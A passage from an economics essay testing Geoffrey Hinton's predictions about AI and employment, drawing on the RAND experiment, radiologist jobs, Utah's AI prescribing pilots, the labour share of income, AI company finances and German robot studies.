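This is a serious problem for Hinton's argument, because the experiment included the situation he described. Thousands of people could have unlimited free care, and they used less than 50% more than people who paid most of the bill. Care takes time even when it is free, and some of it, such as a colonoscopy, is unpleasant.

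### Why doctors might keep their jobs anyway

The figure of 28 comes from applying a 1970s estimate to a much larger change than RAND tested, and it covers only how patients respond to the price they pay. Insurers and governments pay most medical bills. In a tax-funded health service, patients may pay nothing whether a consultation costs the service $100 or $20. If the government keeps the budget the same, the service can buy five times as many consultations, as Hinton supposed. But a finance minister might prefer to cut the budget. The minister could cite the RAND experiment, in which the extra care made no measurable difference to the health of most participants, though it did help poorer patients with high blood pressure.

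Waiting lists also hide demand, because some people put up with a bad knee rather than join the list. Suppose a clinic with 100 doctors treats 100 patients a week, receives 100 new ones and has 2,000 waiting. If its doctors become five times as efficient, they can treat 500 a week, so the backlog will keep them all busy for only five weeks. After that the clinic needs only 20 doctors, unless the shorter wait brings in more new patients every week.

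Some of those patients may never have seen a doctor because they couldn't get to one or couldn't take time off work. RAND varied what people paid, but not how far they had to travel or how long they had to wait. An AI that answers at midnight could raise demand much more than a lower bill would. The experiment also left out everyone over 65, the age group that needs the most care.

Patients now have treatments that didn't exist in 1976, and richer societies tend to spend more on health, so demand can rise even if the price stays the same. To keep all 100 doctors busy at an elasticity of 0.2, demand would have to grow 3.6-fold for reasons other than price. That would take about 43 years at 3% annual growth, or about 26 at 5%. If AI takes 40 years to make doctors five times as efficient, ordinary growth might well protect their jobs, but it almost certainly won't if AI takes only ten.

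Two other complications weaken Hinton's case. Patients can bring treatment forward when they know care will soon cost more, so the RAND families responded about twice as strongly to temporary price changes as to lasting ones. AI would presumably make care cheaper permanently, so the response would probably be weaker. Also, American hospitals negotiate prices with insurers or receive fees set by the government, so prices don't automatically follow costs. If a hospital keeps the whole saving, patients have no reason to use more care, and 20 doctors can do the work of 100.

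Hinton also treated doctors' time as if it were the whole cost of health care. Take an operation that costs $10,000, of which $2,000 pays for the surgeon and the rest for nurses, equipment and the bed. A surgeon who is five times as efficient saves $1,600, so the price falls by only 16%. Even at an elasticity of 1, people have just 19% more operations:

1.19 / 5 = 0.24

The hospital needs 24 surgeons instead of 100, but 19% more nurses. AI could provide five times as much health care for the same price only if it also made nursing, scanners, drugs and buildings five times as cheap. If it helps only doctors, health care as a whole could gain jobs while doctors lose them, the opposite of what Hinton's example suggests.

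### The advice to stop training radiologists

Hinton's best-known forecast about jobs was about radiologists, the doctors who use scans and X-rays to diagnose disease, and it was wrong. At a machine learning conference in Toronto in 2016, he compared them to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff and hasn't yet looked down. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said. He thought it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Inside Story also quotes him as saying that "we've got plenty of radiologists already".

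Gans, who was there, distinguishes Hinton's prediction about how well AI would perform from his advice. The advice also assumed that radiologists do little except read scans, that the number of scans wouldn't grow much, and that the law would let software work without a doctor. Hinton didn't defend these assumptions.

The ten-year period ended in 2026. The economist Christoph Herpfer told Fortune that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% since the forecast (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*). Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, 9% more than the year before. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 posts, and a fifth of them had been open for more than 60 days. Hinton was wrong about demand, and also wrong that there were already plenty of radiologists.

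Some other figures are less useful. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports that the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff grew by 55% to 400, but a famous hospital can recruit from others, so its growth may not reflect the whole profession. The same article cites a forecast that the supply of radiologists will grow by 26% over 30 years, which is less than 1% a year. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* reports an official projection that radiology jobs will grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations. Radiologists are doing very well, but neither forecast shows a boom in their numbers. Residency takes five or six years, so a shortage raises pay long before it increases the number of radiologists.

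### How Hinton explains the mistake

Hinton has given more than one explanation for his failed prediction about radiologists. In 2025 he told the New York Times that he had focused too narrowly on image analysis and had been wrong about the speed of change but not its direction, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*. He now expects AI to make radiologists more efficient and more accurate. In 2026 he also cited elastic demand and the other work radiologists do.

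If Hinton was wrong only about speed, radiologists should still worry, but if he overlooked the rest of their job, people in other varied jobs can take some comfort. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, he also said that he had been speaking only about image analysis. That is hard to reconcile with his 2016 remarks, in which he compared radiologists themselves to the coyote and told hospitals to stop training them.

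Radiologists have plenty of other work. They advise other doctors, monitor patients and in some cases carry out procedures. Herpfer expects that when AI saves them time, they will spend it on these tasks.

Elastic demand is a less certain explanation. Radiology caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, and Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes some of the increase to AI tools that made imaging cheaper and faster. But Americans also got older, and more of them had health insurance. Both changes would have increased the number of scans without AI, so the growth doesn't show that demand is elastic.

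AI has also helped radiologists much less than Hinton's argument about doctors assumes. Jeff Chang, a former emergency radiologist, co-founded Rad AI, whose software drafts the conclusions of radiology reports. He says it saves a radiologist close to an hour per shift. If a shift lasts ten hours, the same work now takes nine, and a hospital with no extra patients would need 10% fewer radiologists. With 25% more cases, it needs

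0.9 × 1.25 = 1.125

or about 12% more of them. That is close to the actual growth of 10%, though partly by luck, since not every radiologist uses such a tool. A 25% rise in cases easily outweighs a saving of one hour in ten. It would not outweigh a fivefold gain, because the hospital would then need only a quarter of its radiologists.

### What the radiology case proves

The radiology forecast is good evidence that Hinton can be badly overconfident about jobs, even when he is right about the direction of the technology. He called the outcome obvious and set a deadline, which passed without it happening. Such forecasts can also do damage. Tonie Reincke, a radiologist in Texas, told Fortune that she worries this kind of talk will discourage medical students. If all medical students had followed Hinton's advice in 2016, the country would have lost about a decade of new radiologists during a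 shortage.

But the radiology case is much weaker evidence about his wider forecast. Radiologists have varied work, a growing number of patients and a legal monopoly on part of what they do, while a call-centre worker may have none of these. Hinton has also corrected his method, and now asks what else a job involves and whether people want more of what it provides. Asking those questions earlier would have given him good reason not to write off radiologists, and his forecast for workers who answer letters of complaint may still be right.

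Hinton's wrong forecast about radiology does not show that AI will never replace an occupation. Anyone who draws that conclusion repeats his mistake of generalising from how one technology handled one task.

### Doctors and office staff

Hinton's examples of a safe job and a shrinking one both come from health care, since the shrinking job is his niece's at a health service. Hospitals also employ receptionists, billing clerks and coders, who translate each diagnosis into the codes that insurers require. Patients don't want more billing the way they want more treatment.

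Suppose a hospital has 700 clinical staff and 300 office staff. AI doubles what each office worker can do, the amount of paperwork stays the same, and the hospital cuts 150 office jobs. If it also treats more patients and hires 10% more clinical staff, it adds 70 jobs, for a net loss of 80. Clinical staff would have to grow by about 21% for the total to stay the same. Even then, few of the 150 office workers could become nurses without years of training.

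However, the amount of paperwork might grow. If AI can write an appeal against an insurer's refusal in one minute, hospitals will probably appeal more often, and insurers will have more appeals to answer. This elastic demand would protect office jobs only if people still had to handle the appeals, and insurers can use AI for that too.

Doctors also do a lot of office work. One who spends six hours of a ten-hour day with patients and four on notes and letters could see at most two thirds more patients if AI took over all the writing. To become five times as efficient, the doctor would have to hand over much of the diagnosis and treatment as well. Hinton's argument therefore requires AI that can practise a good deal of medicine, and hospitals might then reconsider how many doctors they need to supervise it.

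### Health care jobs in 2025 and 2026

Health care has been one of the few reliable sources of new jobs in the United States. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that the sector added 46,000 jobs in November 2025, after averaging 39,000 a month, or 468,000 in total, over the previous 12 months. By the Bureau's first estimate, the whole economy gained 584,000 jobs in 2025, so health care supplied roughly four fifths of them, though the two figures cover slightly different months and the Bureau revises its estimates.

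Growth has been less steady in 2026. In February, health care lost 28,000 jobs because of strikes, according to Trading Economics' *US Economy Adds 64K Jobs in November*. Doctors' offices lost 37,000 while hospitals gained 12,000. Rainey (2026) reported in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that health care was growing again in October and added 17,000 jobs in November, fewer than in previous months. Total employment fell by 6,000 in November, so the rest of the economy lost 23,000 jobs. The slowdown is worth watching, but one weak month doesn't show that AI has started to replace nurses.

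AI isn't needed to explain the growth either. The population is ageing, more people have insurance, and patients don't put off hip replacements when share prices fall. A nurse can't wash and dress many more patients in an hour than a nurse could 50 years ago, whereas a factory worker can make far more cars. Industries whose productivity grows slowly need more workers to meet rising demand, and health care has been one of them. Hinton imagines that AI will end this slow productivity growth, which would make the past decade of hiring a poor guide to the next.

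### Utah lets an AI prescribe

Utah is testing whether AI can do some of a doctor's work instead of just helping with it. The state's first experiment, which began in January 2026, covers repeat prescriptions. An AI from the company Doctronic checks whether a patient should continue a medicine that a doctor has already prescribed. It may not start a new treatment or handle controlled substances, such as opioids.

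TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reported the results the state published after five months. Of every 1,000 requests, the AI recommended renewal in 720 and passed the other 280 to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, or about 655, and wanted more information, such as a blood test, before approving the other 65. They thought about 87 of the 280 referrals were too cautious.

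Doctors were still checking every renewal at this stage. If they later checked only a tenth of the AI's recommendations, they would handle 280 referrals and 72 checks, or 352 cases instead of 1,000. Requests would have to almost triple for doctors to handle as many cases as before. People who take blood pressure tablets every day won't take three times as many just because renewing them is easier, although more people might keep taking them.

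In October 2026 Utah went further and approved an AI from Nolla Health to write new prescriptions for acne, starting at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review). Patients fill in a questionnaire, scan their face from five angles and get a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes. The table shows how doctors' involvement shrinks, based on the company's description in ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026).

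| Stage | Patients | When doctors review prescriptions | Reviews per 100 prescriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Before the patient receives them; two doctors each time | 200 |
| 2 | Up to 500 | Afterwards, at least once a week | 100 |
| 3 | Later patients | Afterwards, in a monthly sample | 10, plus every referral and side effect |

To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement between the AI and the doctors, no serious harm to any patient and written approval from the state. The first stage must last at least four weeks and the second at least eight. The pilot started on 5 October, so the third stage can't begin before 28 December, and until then doctors will review every prescription.

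The test is stricter than it would be for a chatbot that gives general advice, but it covers few patients. If none of the first 100 patients comes to serious harm, the true risk could still be as high as about 3%. After 500 patients without serious harm, it could still be about 0.6%. That may be acceptable for acne because the AI can prescribe only mild skin treatments, such as creams, and must turn away children, pregnant women and people with severe acne. A test of an AI that prescribes heart drugs would need far more patients.

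Zach Boyd, who runs Utah's AI office, said the state has too few health workers, long waits and high prices, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that dermatologists could spend less time on basic acne and more on melanoma. This is the best case for Hinton's optimism about health care. While there is a shortage, an AI that handles the easy cases leaves doctors with more important work, and people who would never have paid for an appointment get treatment.

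But the AI would provide the extra treatment. In the third stage, a doctor would review about one prescription in ten, which takes less time than an appointment. Hinton assumed that five times as much care would keep the same number of doctors busy. Here, patients could get five times as much acne treatment while doctors spent less time on acne than before. Dermatologists would depend on having enough melanoma patients, and cheaper acne cream wouldn't increase the number of people with melanoma.

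### What licences and liability protect

Utah normally requires a licence to practise medicine, and this protects doctors from competition. But the state can relax this kind of rule for an individual company for up to 12 months, then grant up to two one-year extensions, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The state created this power only in 2024 and was using it on prescriptions within two years.

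Doctors have tried to slow this down. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter asking the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) records that the state refused the next day, on the grounds that doctors were still reviewing every renewal. The board only advises the department, but its objections had some effect. Its members now meet regularly with the AI office to discuss new proposals, and the office has tightened the Doctronic agreement. The agreement now requires 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines, instead of 250 in total, before that group can move to lighter review.

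Every prescription in these pilots still goes out under a human doctor's name and licence. This gives patients someone to hold responsible, but it doesn't protect many jobs, since one doctor can take responsibility for thousands of prescriptions. Radiologists have stronger protection. Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes for older and poorer Americans, pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor does the final reading, so doctors can't just check a sample of one scan in ten. But the rule sets no minimum time for each reading. If an AI draft let a radiologist finish in a fifth of the time, the hospital could obey the rule with far fewer radiologists.

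Liability is the other protection. A hospital knows roughly who will pay if something goes wrong when it relies on a doctor, but this is much less clear when it relies on an AI. Utah agreed not to enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct against Doctronic, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), but patients can still sue. The state requires the companies to carry malpractice insurance or set aside their own money for claims. Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that the courts haven't worked out whether the company behind the AI is as responsible as a doctor would be, mostly because nobody has asked them to decide.

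This uncertainty makes hospitals cautious, which protects doctors' jobs for now. The uncertainty will probably fade as claims reach the courts and insurers learn what AI mistakes cost. Suppose a doctor's review costs $15 per prescription and saves an average of $2 in compensation for mistakes. A company would then save money by dropping the review wherever the law allowed it, so doctors can't count on liability to protect their jobs once AI makes few mistakes.

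Doctors are therefore safer than most office workers, mainly because of the law, the shortage of doctors and an ageing population, and only partly because of the elastic demand that Hinton relies on. His niece answers letters of complaint in the same sector, but she lacks most of these protections because her job doesn't require a medical licence.

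## Are profits rising at workers' expense?

Hinton also predicted "a huge rise in profits", with most people becoming poorer, and American profits have risen. In the third quarter of 2026, companies were earning $4.42 trillion a year, 23% more than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Corporate Earnings Rise to 13.37% of U.S. GDP* (2026). The economy grew by only 6% over that year, before adjusting for inflation, so earnings rose from about 11.5% of GDP to 13.4%. Profits grew fastest in the spring, rising by $384 billion in the second quarter and $206 billion in the third, both at yearly rates, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026).

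Pay has lagged far behind profits. Private-sector wages rose by 3.1% in the year to September but fell by 0.6% after inflation, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Cost Index* (2026). Union members' wages rose by 4.3%, just enough to beat inflation, while other workers' wages rose by 3.0%. That fits Acemoglu and Johnson's emphasis on bargaining power, though unions often negotiate several years' pay at once, so some of the rise may make up for earlier inflation.

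Profits and pay have both moved in the direction Hinton described. But he expected this to happen because companies would replace workers with AI, and there are other good explanations.

### Less than half of national income

International Business Times reported in December 2026 that employees' pay and benefits had fallen to 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total that people and companies earn from production. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) attributes the figure to the Commerce Department. If employees had kept their 2025 share of 50.9%, they would receive about $430 billion more a year, or roughly $2,700 for each of the country's 160 million jobs.

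Employees are on track in 2026 to receive less than half of gross domestic income for the first year since 1929. Their share in the third quarter, the latest available, is not a record low, because the share in 1929 was 49.5%, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic income* (2025). The third-quarter figure could still be revised. The bureau's *Shares of gross domestic income* (2026) lowered the share for 2024 to 51.4%, from 51.9% in the 2025 table, and an upward revision of the same size would bring the third-quarter share back above half.

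The comparison with 1929 is also misleading, because the figure covers only employees. If a plumber leaves a firm and earns the same money working for himself, employees' share of income falls although nobody is worse off. Far more Americans worked for themselves in 1929, many of them on farms, so the share of income that came from work was well above 49.5%.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics has a separate measure of the labour share that is meant to include the self-employed. Its *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts that share at 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. It was 63.9% at the start of 2000, as Crosby points out in *A new low for American workers* (2026). She calls it a share of GDP, but it covers only businesses outside farming, which produce about three quarters of GDP. The share probably fell again in the third quarter, when labour costs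 per unit of output fell at a yearly rate of 0.7%, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026).

To include the self-employed, the Bureau has to estimate how much of their income comes from their work. It assumes that their work earns the same per hour as that of employees in the same sector. If a lawyer with her own practice makes $300 an hour and employees in her sector average $50, the Bureau treats $50 as pay and $250 as income from capital, although arguably all of it comes from her work.

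**Depreciation** can also make owners look richer than they are. Both labour shares count the money companies need to replace worn-out equipment as part of total income, but companies cannot spend it on anything else without running the business down. If an economy produces $100, pays workers $50 and needs $15 for replacements, workers receive 50% of gross income but 59% of what is left after replacements. Chips wear out or become obsolete much faster than factory buildings, so a shift towards data centres can lower labour's gross share without making owners better off. Depreciation does not explain the rise in profits, because the official profit figure already deducts it.

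Pay in shares also complicates the figures, especially at AI companies. The national accounts count shares as pay roughly when employees receive them or cash them in, which may be years after the work. A big stock market listing can therefore raise recorded pay in a single quarter. If an engineer receives shares worth $200,000 and they then triple in value, the extra $400,000 counts as neither pay nor profit.

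### Prices rose faster than pay

None of these problems explains why the share fell so much in a single year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures for all businesses suggest that inflation was a large part of the reason.

| Change, business sector | 2024 | 2025 | Year to second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | +3.0% | +2.2% | +2.1% |
| Hourly pay and benefits | +5.4% | +4.5% | +3.5% |
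| Hourly pay and benefits after consumer price inflation | +2.4% | +1.7% | −0.3% |
| Price of business output | +2.0% | +2.4% | +4.7% |

Workers keep a constant share of what they produce if their pay rises as fast as output per hour and prices combined. In the last column, that would have taken

1.021 × 1.047 = 1.069

or a rise of 6.9%, but pay rose by only 3.5%. If prices had risen at the 2025 rate, the same pay rise would have fallen short by only about one percentage point.

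Output per hour grew at only about its average rate since 1947, so there is still no sign of AI replacing workers on a large scale. A burst of inflation often raises profits before wages, because companies can change their prices in a week while most employees wait a year for a pay rise. AI may have contributed a little to that inflation, since computing is scarce and expensive. But higher prices can raise profits without any workers being replaced, as happens at an oil company when oil prices rise.

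Hinton could reply that workers who fear for their jobs are less likely to ask for more money. This is plausible, and AI could then hold down pay before it had replaced many people. If so, pay should lag most in the occupations most exposed to AI, but the payroll study of young workers found that their base pay had hardly changed.

The table also counts against the claim that most people are already poorer. Average hourly pay still bought about 2% more in the second quarter of 2026 than in early 2024. If pay catches up with prices, as it often does after a burst of inflation, the past year's loss will be temporary.

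### A decline that began long before ChatGPT

Employees' share of gross domestic income peaked at 58.4% in 1970 and had already fallen to 51.7% by 2022. ChatGPT was released in the last weeks of that year, and the share has since fallen another 2.1 points. That is faster than the average decline between 1970 and 2022, but slower than the steepest falls in that period.

| Period | Employees' share at the start | At the end | Fall in points |
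|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 to 2006 | 56.5% | 53.4% | 3.1 |
| 2008 to 2012 | 55.3% | 52.3% | 3.0 |
| 2020 to 2022 | 54.6% | 51.7% | 2.9 |
| 2022 to third quarter of 2026 | 51.7% | 49.6% | 2.1 |

Workers' share of income usually rises in a recession, because profits drop faster than pay. The falls that began in 2008 and 2020 partly reversed such rises. The latest fall began when the share was already low, so it is harder to explain as a return to normal.

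Economists disagree about the causes of the long decline. In *The American Economy Is Growing, But Workers Are Getting A Shrinking Slice*, Hyatt (2026) mentions weaker unions, the rise of China and new technology. David Autor, David Dorn and colleagues offer another explanation in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020). They found that sales had moved towards very productive companies that spend relatively little of their income on staff.

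Such a shift can lower the labour share even if no company cuts anyone's pay. For example, if ordinary companies produce $95 and pay workers 60% of it, while a chip maker produces $5 and pays workers 10%, the labour share is 57.5%. If the chip maker doubles its output and nothing else changes, workers as a group earn slightly more, but their share drops to 55.2%.

AI could therefore be reducing the labour share by raising profits from chip sales rather than by eliminating jobs. In that case, profits would be rising, as Hinton says, but not at workers' expense.

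### Which companies make the profits

Chip makers and the large cloud companies have made most of the money from AI so far. In the financial year to January 2025, Nvidia reported a net profit of $72.9 billion on revenue of $130.5 billion, or 56 cents on every dollar of sales. Microsoft made $101.8 billion on revenue of $281.7 billion in the year to June 2025, though much of that came from older products such as Office.

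AI developers are in a very different position. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Companies often leave pay in shares out of "adjusted" figures, so the full loss may be larger. Huang's remark that OpenAI's margins were excellent could still be true, because a company can charge much more for an answer than it costs to produce and still lose money after paying for research and for training its next model.

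Because OpenAI buys so much computing, its investors are for now paying for some of Nvidia's success. That part comes mostly at their expense, not at the expense of clerks who have lost their jobs.

Not every company that rents out computing is doing well. CoreWeave, a specialist cloud company, more than doubled its revenue in the quarter to September 2026, but it owed $846 million in net interest against an operating profit of $207 million, according to Jacobides (2026) in *Jensen Huang is back, but his departure exposed something*. Nvidia has agreed to buy some of the capacity that CoreWeave can't sell. In Ohio, Nvidia will guarantee up to $105 billion for the land, power and buildings of a site that OpenAI will lease for 20 years. Jacobides thinks there is a good reason for such deals, since without them each company may wait for the others to invest. But Nvidia could lose a lot of money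 on them if its customers' plans fail.

Accounting rules make an investment boom look especially profitable at the start. If Nvidia spends $4 billion making chips and sells them to a cloud company for $10 billion, it records a $6 billion profit at once. The cloud company spreads the $10 billion cost over five years, at $2 billion a year. Their combined profits therefore rise by $4 billion in the first year, before the chips have earned anything. If the chips never earn anything, the two companies will have lost a combined $4 billion by the end of the fifth year.

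Some of the rise in American profits is probably of this kind. It will last only if customers pay for what the chips produce. Jacobides cites an estimate by Greg Emerson and colleagues at the BCG Institute that the planned data centres would require $2.6 trillion a year in spending on AI by 2030, excluding China. Businesses would pay $1.8 trillion of that, equal to about two fifths of what all American corporations now earn. Businesses could try to recover the money by cutting staff, as Hinton expects. If they couldn't recover it, AI companies' profits would come out of other companies' profits.

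### Revenue, profit and share value

A company can also make its owners rich without making a profit. Anthropic's shares rose 17% on their first day of trading in November 2026, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The offer price had valued it at about $1.5 trillion, so its owners became about $250 billion richer that day without any increase in the company's earnings.

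That $250 billion is not part of GDP, profits or the labour share, because the national accounts don't count a rise in the price of an asset as income. The price reflects what investors hope Anthropic will earn. To give them a return of 5% a year on $1.75 trillion, it would need a yearly profit of

0.05 × $1,750 billion = $87.5 billion

which is more than Nvidia made in the year to January 2025. If the profits don't come, much of this wealth will disappear.

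A small group owns most of Anthropic. The company sold about $81 billion of shares to the public, which was a twentieth of the company at the offer price. Its founders, staff and earlier investors, including Amazon and Google, held nearly all the rest. Anyone whose pension fund owns Amazon shares also has a tiny stake. The Federal Reserve's 2022 survey found that 58% of American families owned some shares, including through retirement accounts.

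But most of those families own very little. In the speech *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, Federal Reserve governor Barr (2026) said the poorest half of Americans hold less than 3% of all wealth and the richest tenth hold 59%. Ownership of company shares is even more concentrated. If the poorest half had owned 1% of Anthropic, in line with their share of publicly traded companies in general, its first-day gain would have brought them less than $40 per household.

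This is the best evidence for Hinton's view that AI will make a few people much richer. It doesn't show that anyone else has become poorer, since shares can rise in value without anyone's wages falling.

### Do falling AI prices help workers?

The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell much faster, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months.

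Even a monopolist usually passes on some of a fall in its costs, so a lower price doesn't prove that competition is working. But a 13-fold fall leaves little room for a large profit margin. A developer that charges 4 cents for an answer and makes 2 cents of profit can't still make 2 cents a year later, when the same answer sells for about 0.3 cents. Developers have evidently been unable to keep the gains from older models, which agrees with Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep very little. They can still charge high prices for their newest models until rivals catch up.

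Cheaper AI mostly benefits its buyer, which in Hinton's example is the employer. Suppose an AI replaces a $60,000 worker for $30,000 a year. If its price followed Epoch AI's trend, a year later it would cost about $2,300 annually, and the employer's annual saving would rise from $30,000 to nearly $58,000. The worker would be worse off, because they would have to work for less than $2,300 a year to undercut the AI.

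Employers may then have to pass the saving on to their own customers. Jacobides quotes a consultancy's managing director as saying that some market research projects now sell for a fifth or less of their old price. Those clients are also companies, so households gain only if the clients pass the saving on too.

Falling AI prices are therefore only weak evidence against Hinton's claim that owners will gain and the workers they replace will lose.

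### How long could wages lag behind?

Britain's Industrial Revolution is the usual precedent for output growing much faster than wages. Allen estimates that output per worker grew almost four times as much as real wages between 1780 and 1840. Someone who started work at 15 in 1800 could have spent most of their working life without seeing the benefits.

Historians disagree about how long the lag lasted. Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson, in *English Workers' Living Standards during the Industrial Revolution* (1983), calculated that real wages nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850. If so, the lag was mostly over by 1820, and the long wars with France may explain much of it. Charles Feinstein used different wage and price figures in *Pessimism Perpetuated* (1998) and found that the average working-class family's standard of living improved by less than 15% between the 1780s and the 1850s,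 which would mean the lag lasted a generation longer.

They also disagree about the cause. Allen argued that new machines increased the demand for capital, which raised profits at workers' expense. Factory owners then invested those profits in more machines, which eventually raised wages. If Allen is right, AI companies' heavy spending on data centres could also raise wages eventually, but this is less likely if AI can also do the jobs that displaced workers would move into.

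Nicholas Crafts rejected the idea that workers had lost much of their share of income. In *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution* (2022), he argued that wages roughly kept up with productivity when measured by the prices of the goods workers made. Workers' living standards lagged because food and other things they bought had become more expensive relative to those goods. Productivity also grew rather slowly, which limited the gains to be shared.

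The choice of prices also affects the American figures. Between 2017 and the second quarter of 2026, output per hour in American businesses grew by 20%, while hourly pay rose by 9.5% after adjusting for consumer prices, or 12.5% after adjusting for the prices businesses charge. More than a quarter of the gap between output and pay therefore comes from the choice of prices, but the rest is a real fall in labour's share. Pay has lagged much less than it did in the Britain Allen studied, and about half of this period came before ChatGPT's release.

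## Do countries with other rules get other results?

Most of the evidence on profits, pay and junior jobs is American, so it can't show whether American rules are to blame. Other countries use the same machines under different laws. If technology alone determined what happens to workers, a robot in Stuttgart should eliminate about as many jobs as the same robot in Detroit. If it eliminates fewer, technology can't be the whole explanation, and Hinton would have some support for blaming the system in which it is used.

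AI is too new for a thorough comparison of countries with different rules. But companies have bought industrial robots in large numbers since the early 1990s, and economists have measured the effects in several countries with nearly the same method.

### Robots in the United States and Germany

Acemoglu and Restrepo, in *Robots and Jobs*, compared American commuting zones, which are areas where people both live and work. Figures on robots exist for each industry but not for each town, so the two economists predicted how many robots a zone would gain from the industries it started with:

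predicted robots = sum over industries of (share of local jobs × robots the industry added per 1,000 workers)

If carmakers add 100 robots per 1,000 workers and no other industry adds any, a town with 20% of its jobs in car plants has a predicted gain of 20 robots per 1,000 workers, and a town without car plants has none. If employment then grows more slowly in the car town, robots may be the reason. But carmakers also buy more robots when cars are selling well, which could hide job losses caused by robots, so Acemoglu and Restrepo relied on how many robots the same industries had bought in Europe. Before 1990, employment trends in the areas that later had the most robots were the same as elsewhere.

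*The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) applies this method to 402 German districts between 1994 and 2014. The table compares its results with those in the published American study, *Robots and Jobs* (2020).

| Effect of one more robot per 1,000 workers | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the population with a job | −0.2 points | +0.01 points |
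| Average wage | −0.42% | −0.04% |
| Jobs per robot | About −3.3 | About +0.3 |

The American figure of 3.3 jobs lost per robot assumes that 60% of people work. That makes 1,667 people for every 1,000 workers, and 0.2% of 1,667 is 3.3. Robots had eliminated about 400,000 jobs nationwide, according to MIT Sloan, or roughly 0.3% of American employment.

Neither of the German totals differs significantly from zero. Even with the wider of the paper's two margins of error, the German share of people in work fell by no more than about 0.11 points, so the difference from the American result is probably real. Germany had far more robots per worker than the United States, so a lack of robots doesn't explain the difference.

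German factories did lose jobs, about 1.7 for each robot. Other local employers added about two, mostly firms that sell services such as computing, cleaning and security to other businesses. These two figures are less certain than the total, and neither is statistically significant under the stricter of the paper's methods. Some of the new service jobs may also be factory jobs that were outsourced. If a car plant dismisses its cleaners and hires a cleaning company, the cleaning jobs count as services instead of manufacturing, even if the same people do the work.

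### Who lost out in Germany

Robots made German factory workers more likely to stay with their original employer. About three quarters of this effect came from people who moved to a different occupation in the same plant, usually one with less routine work and higher pay. Workers who had to leave their plant lost a good deal of income.

More than half of the decline in factory jobs came from young people starting their careers in services instead. More of them also went to university. Dauth and colleagues think these young people may have ended up better off, but a school-leaver who wanted an apprenticeship at the local factory was less likely to get one.

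Economists have found a very similar pattern in American jobs exposed to AI, where companies have hired fewer beginners and kept their existing staff.

### Unions or exports?

Strong unions are an obvious explanation for the German result. Dauth and colleagues tested this by splitting the districts in half according to the share of workers in a union in 1993. For each extra robot per 1,000 workers, manufacturing employment fell by 0.26% in the more unionised half and 0.75% in the other. Robots made workers more likely to stay at their original plant in both halves, but the effect was twice as large in the more unionised half.

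The difference in job losses is about 0.5 points, with a margin of error of at least 0.9 points, so it could be due to chance and is only weak evidence for unions. Dauth and colleagues also warn that the two groups of districts may differ in other ways.

Exports are the main rival explanation. Dauth and colleagues found that robots in car plants and all other robots both reduced factory employment, but only the robots in car plants brought new jobs in services. Germany sells cars all over the world, so a carmaker that cuts its costs can find many more customers and then needs more software, security guards and cleaners. This is Hinton's point about elastic demand, applied to a factory. Exports can't create jobs this way in every country at once, because German carmakers take some of their extra sales from foreign competitors.

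Judging by these results, unions may have affected who lost factory jobs, while car exports probably did more to create jobs elsewhere. A country that copied German labour law but had no companies like Volkswagen or BMW might protect its existing factory workers and still lose jobs overall.

Nobody can isolate the effect of the law by comparing national totals, because there are too few countries and they differ in too many ways. Research by Daisuke Adachi and co-authors found that robots increased employment in Japan, for example, but Japan has a shrinking workforce and large exports as well as companies that are reluctant to dismiss people.

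### Comparing plants with and without a works council

A comparison within one country avoids much of this problem. In German workplaces with at least five permanent staff, employees may elect a **works council**, which represents them to management. The council can oppose dismissals and transfers, and only a labour court can overrule it. It also has a say over working hours and the monitoring of staff, but it has no mandate to bargain over wages. In 2015, 41% of German workers had a council. The share was 89% in plants with more than 500 employees and 9% in those with five to 50.

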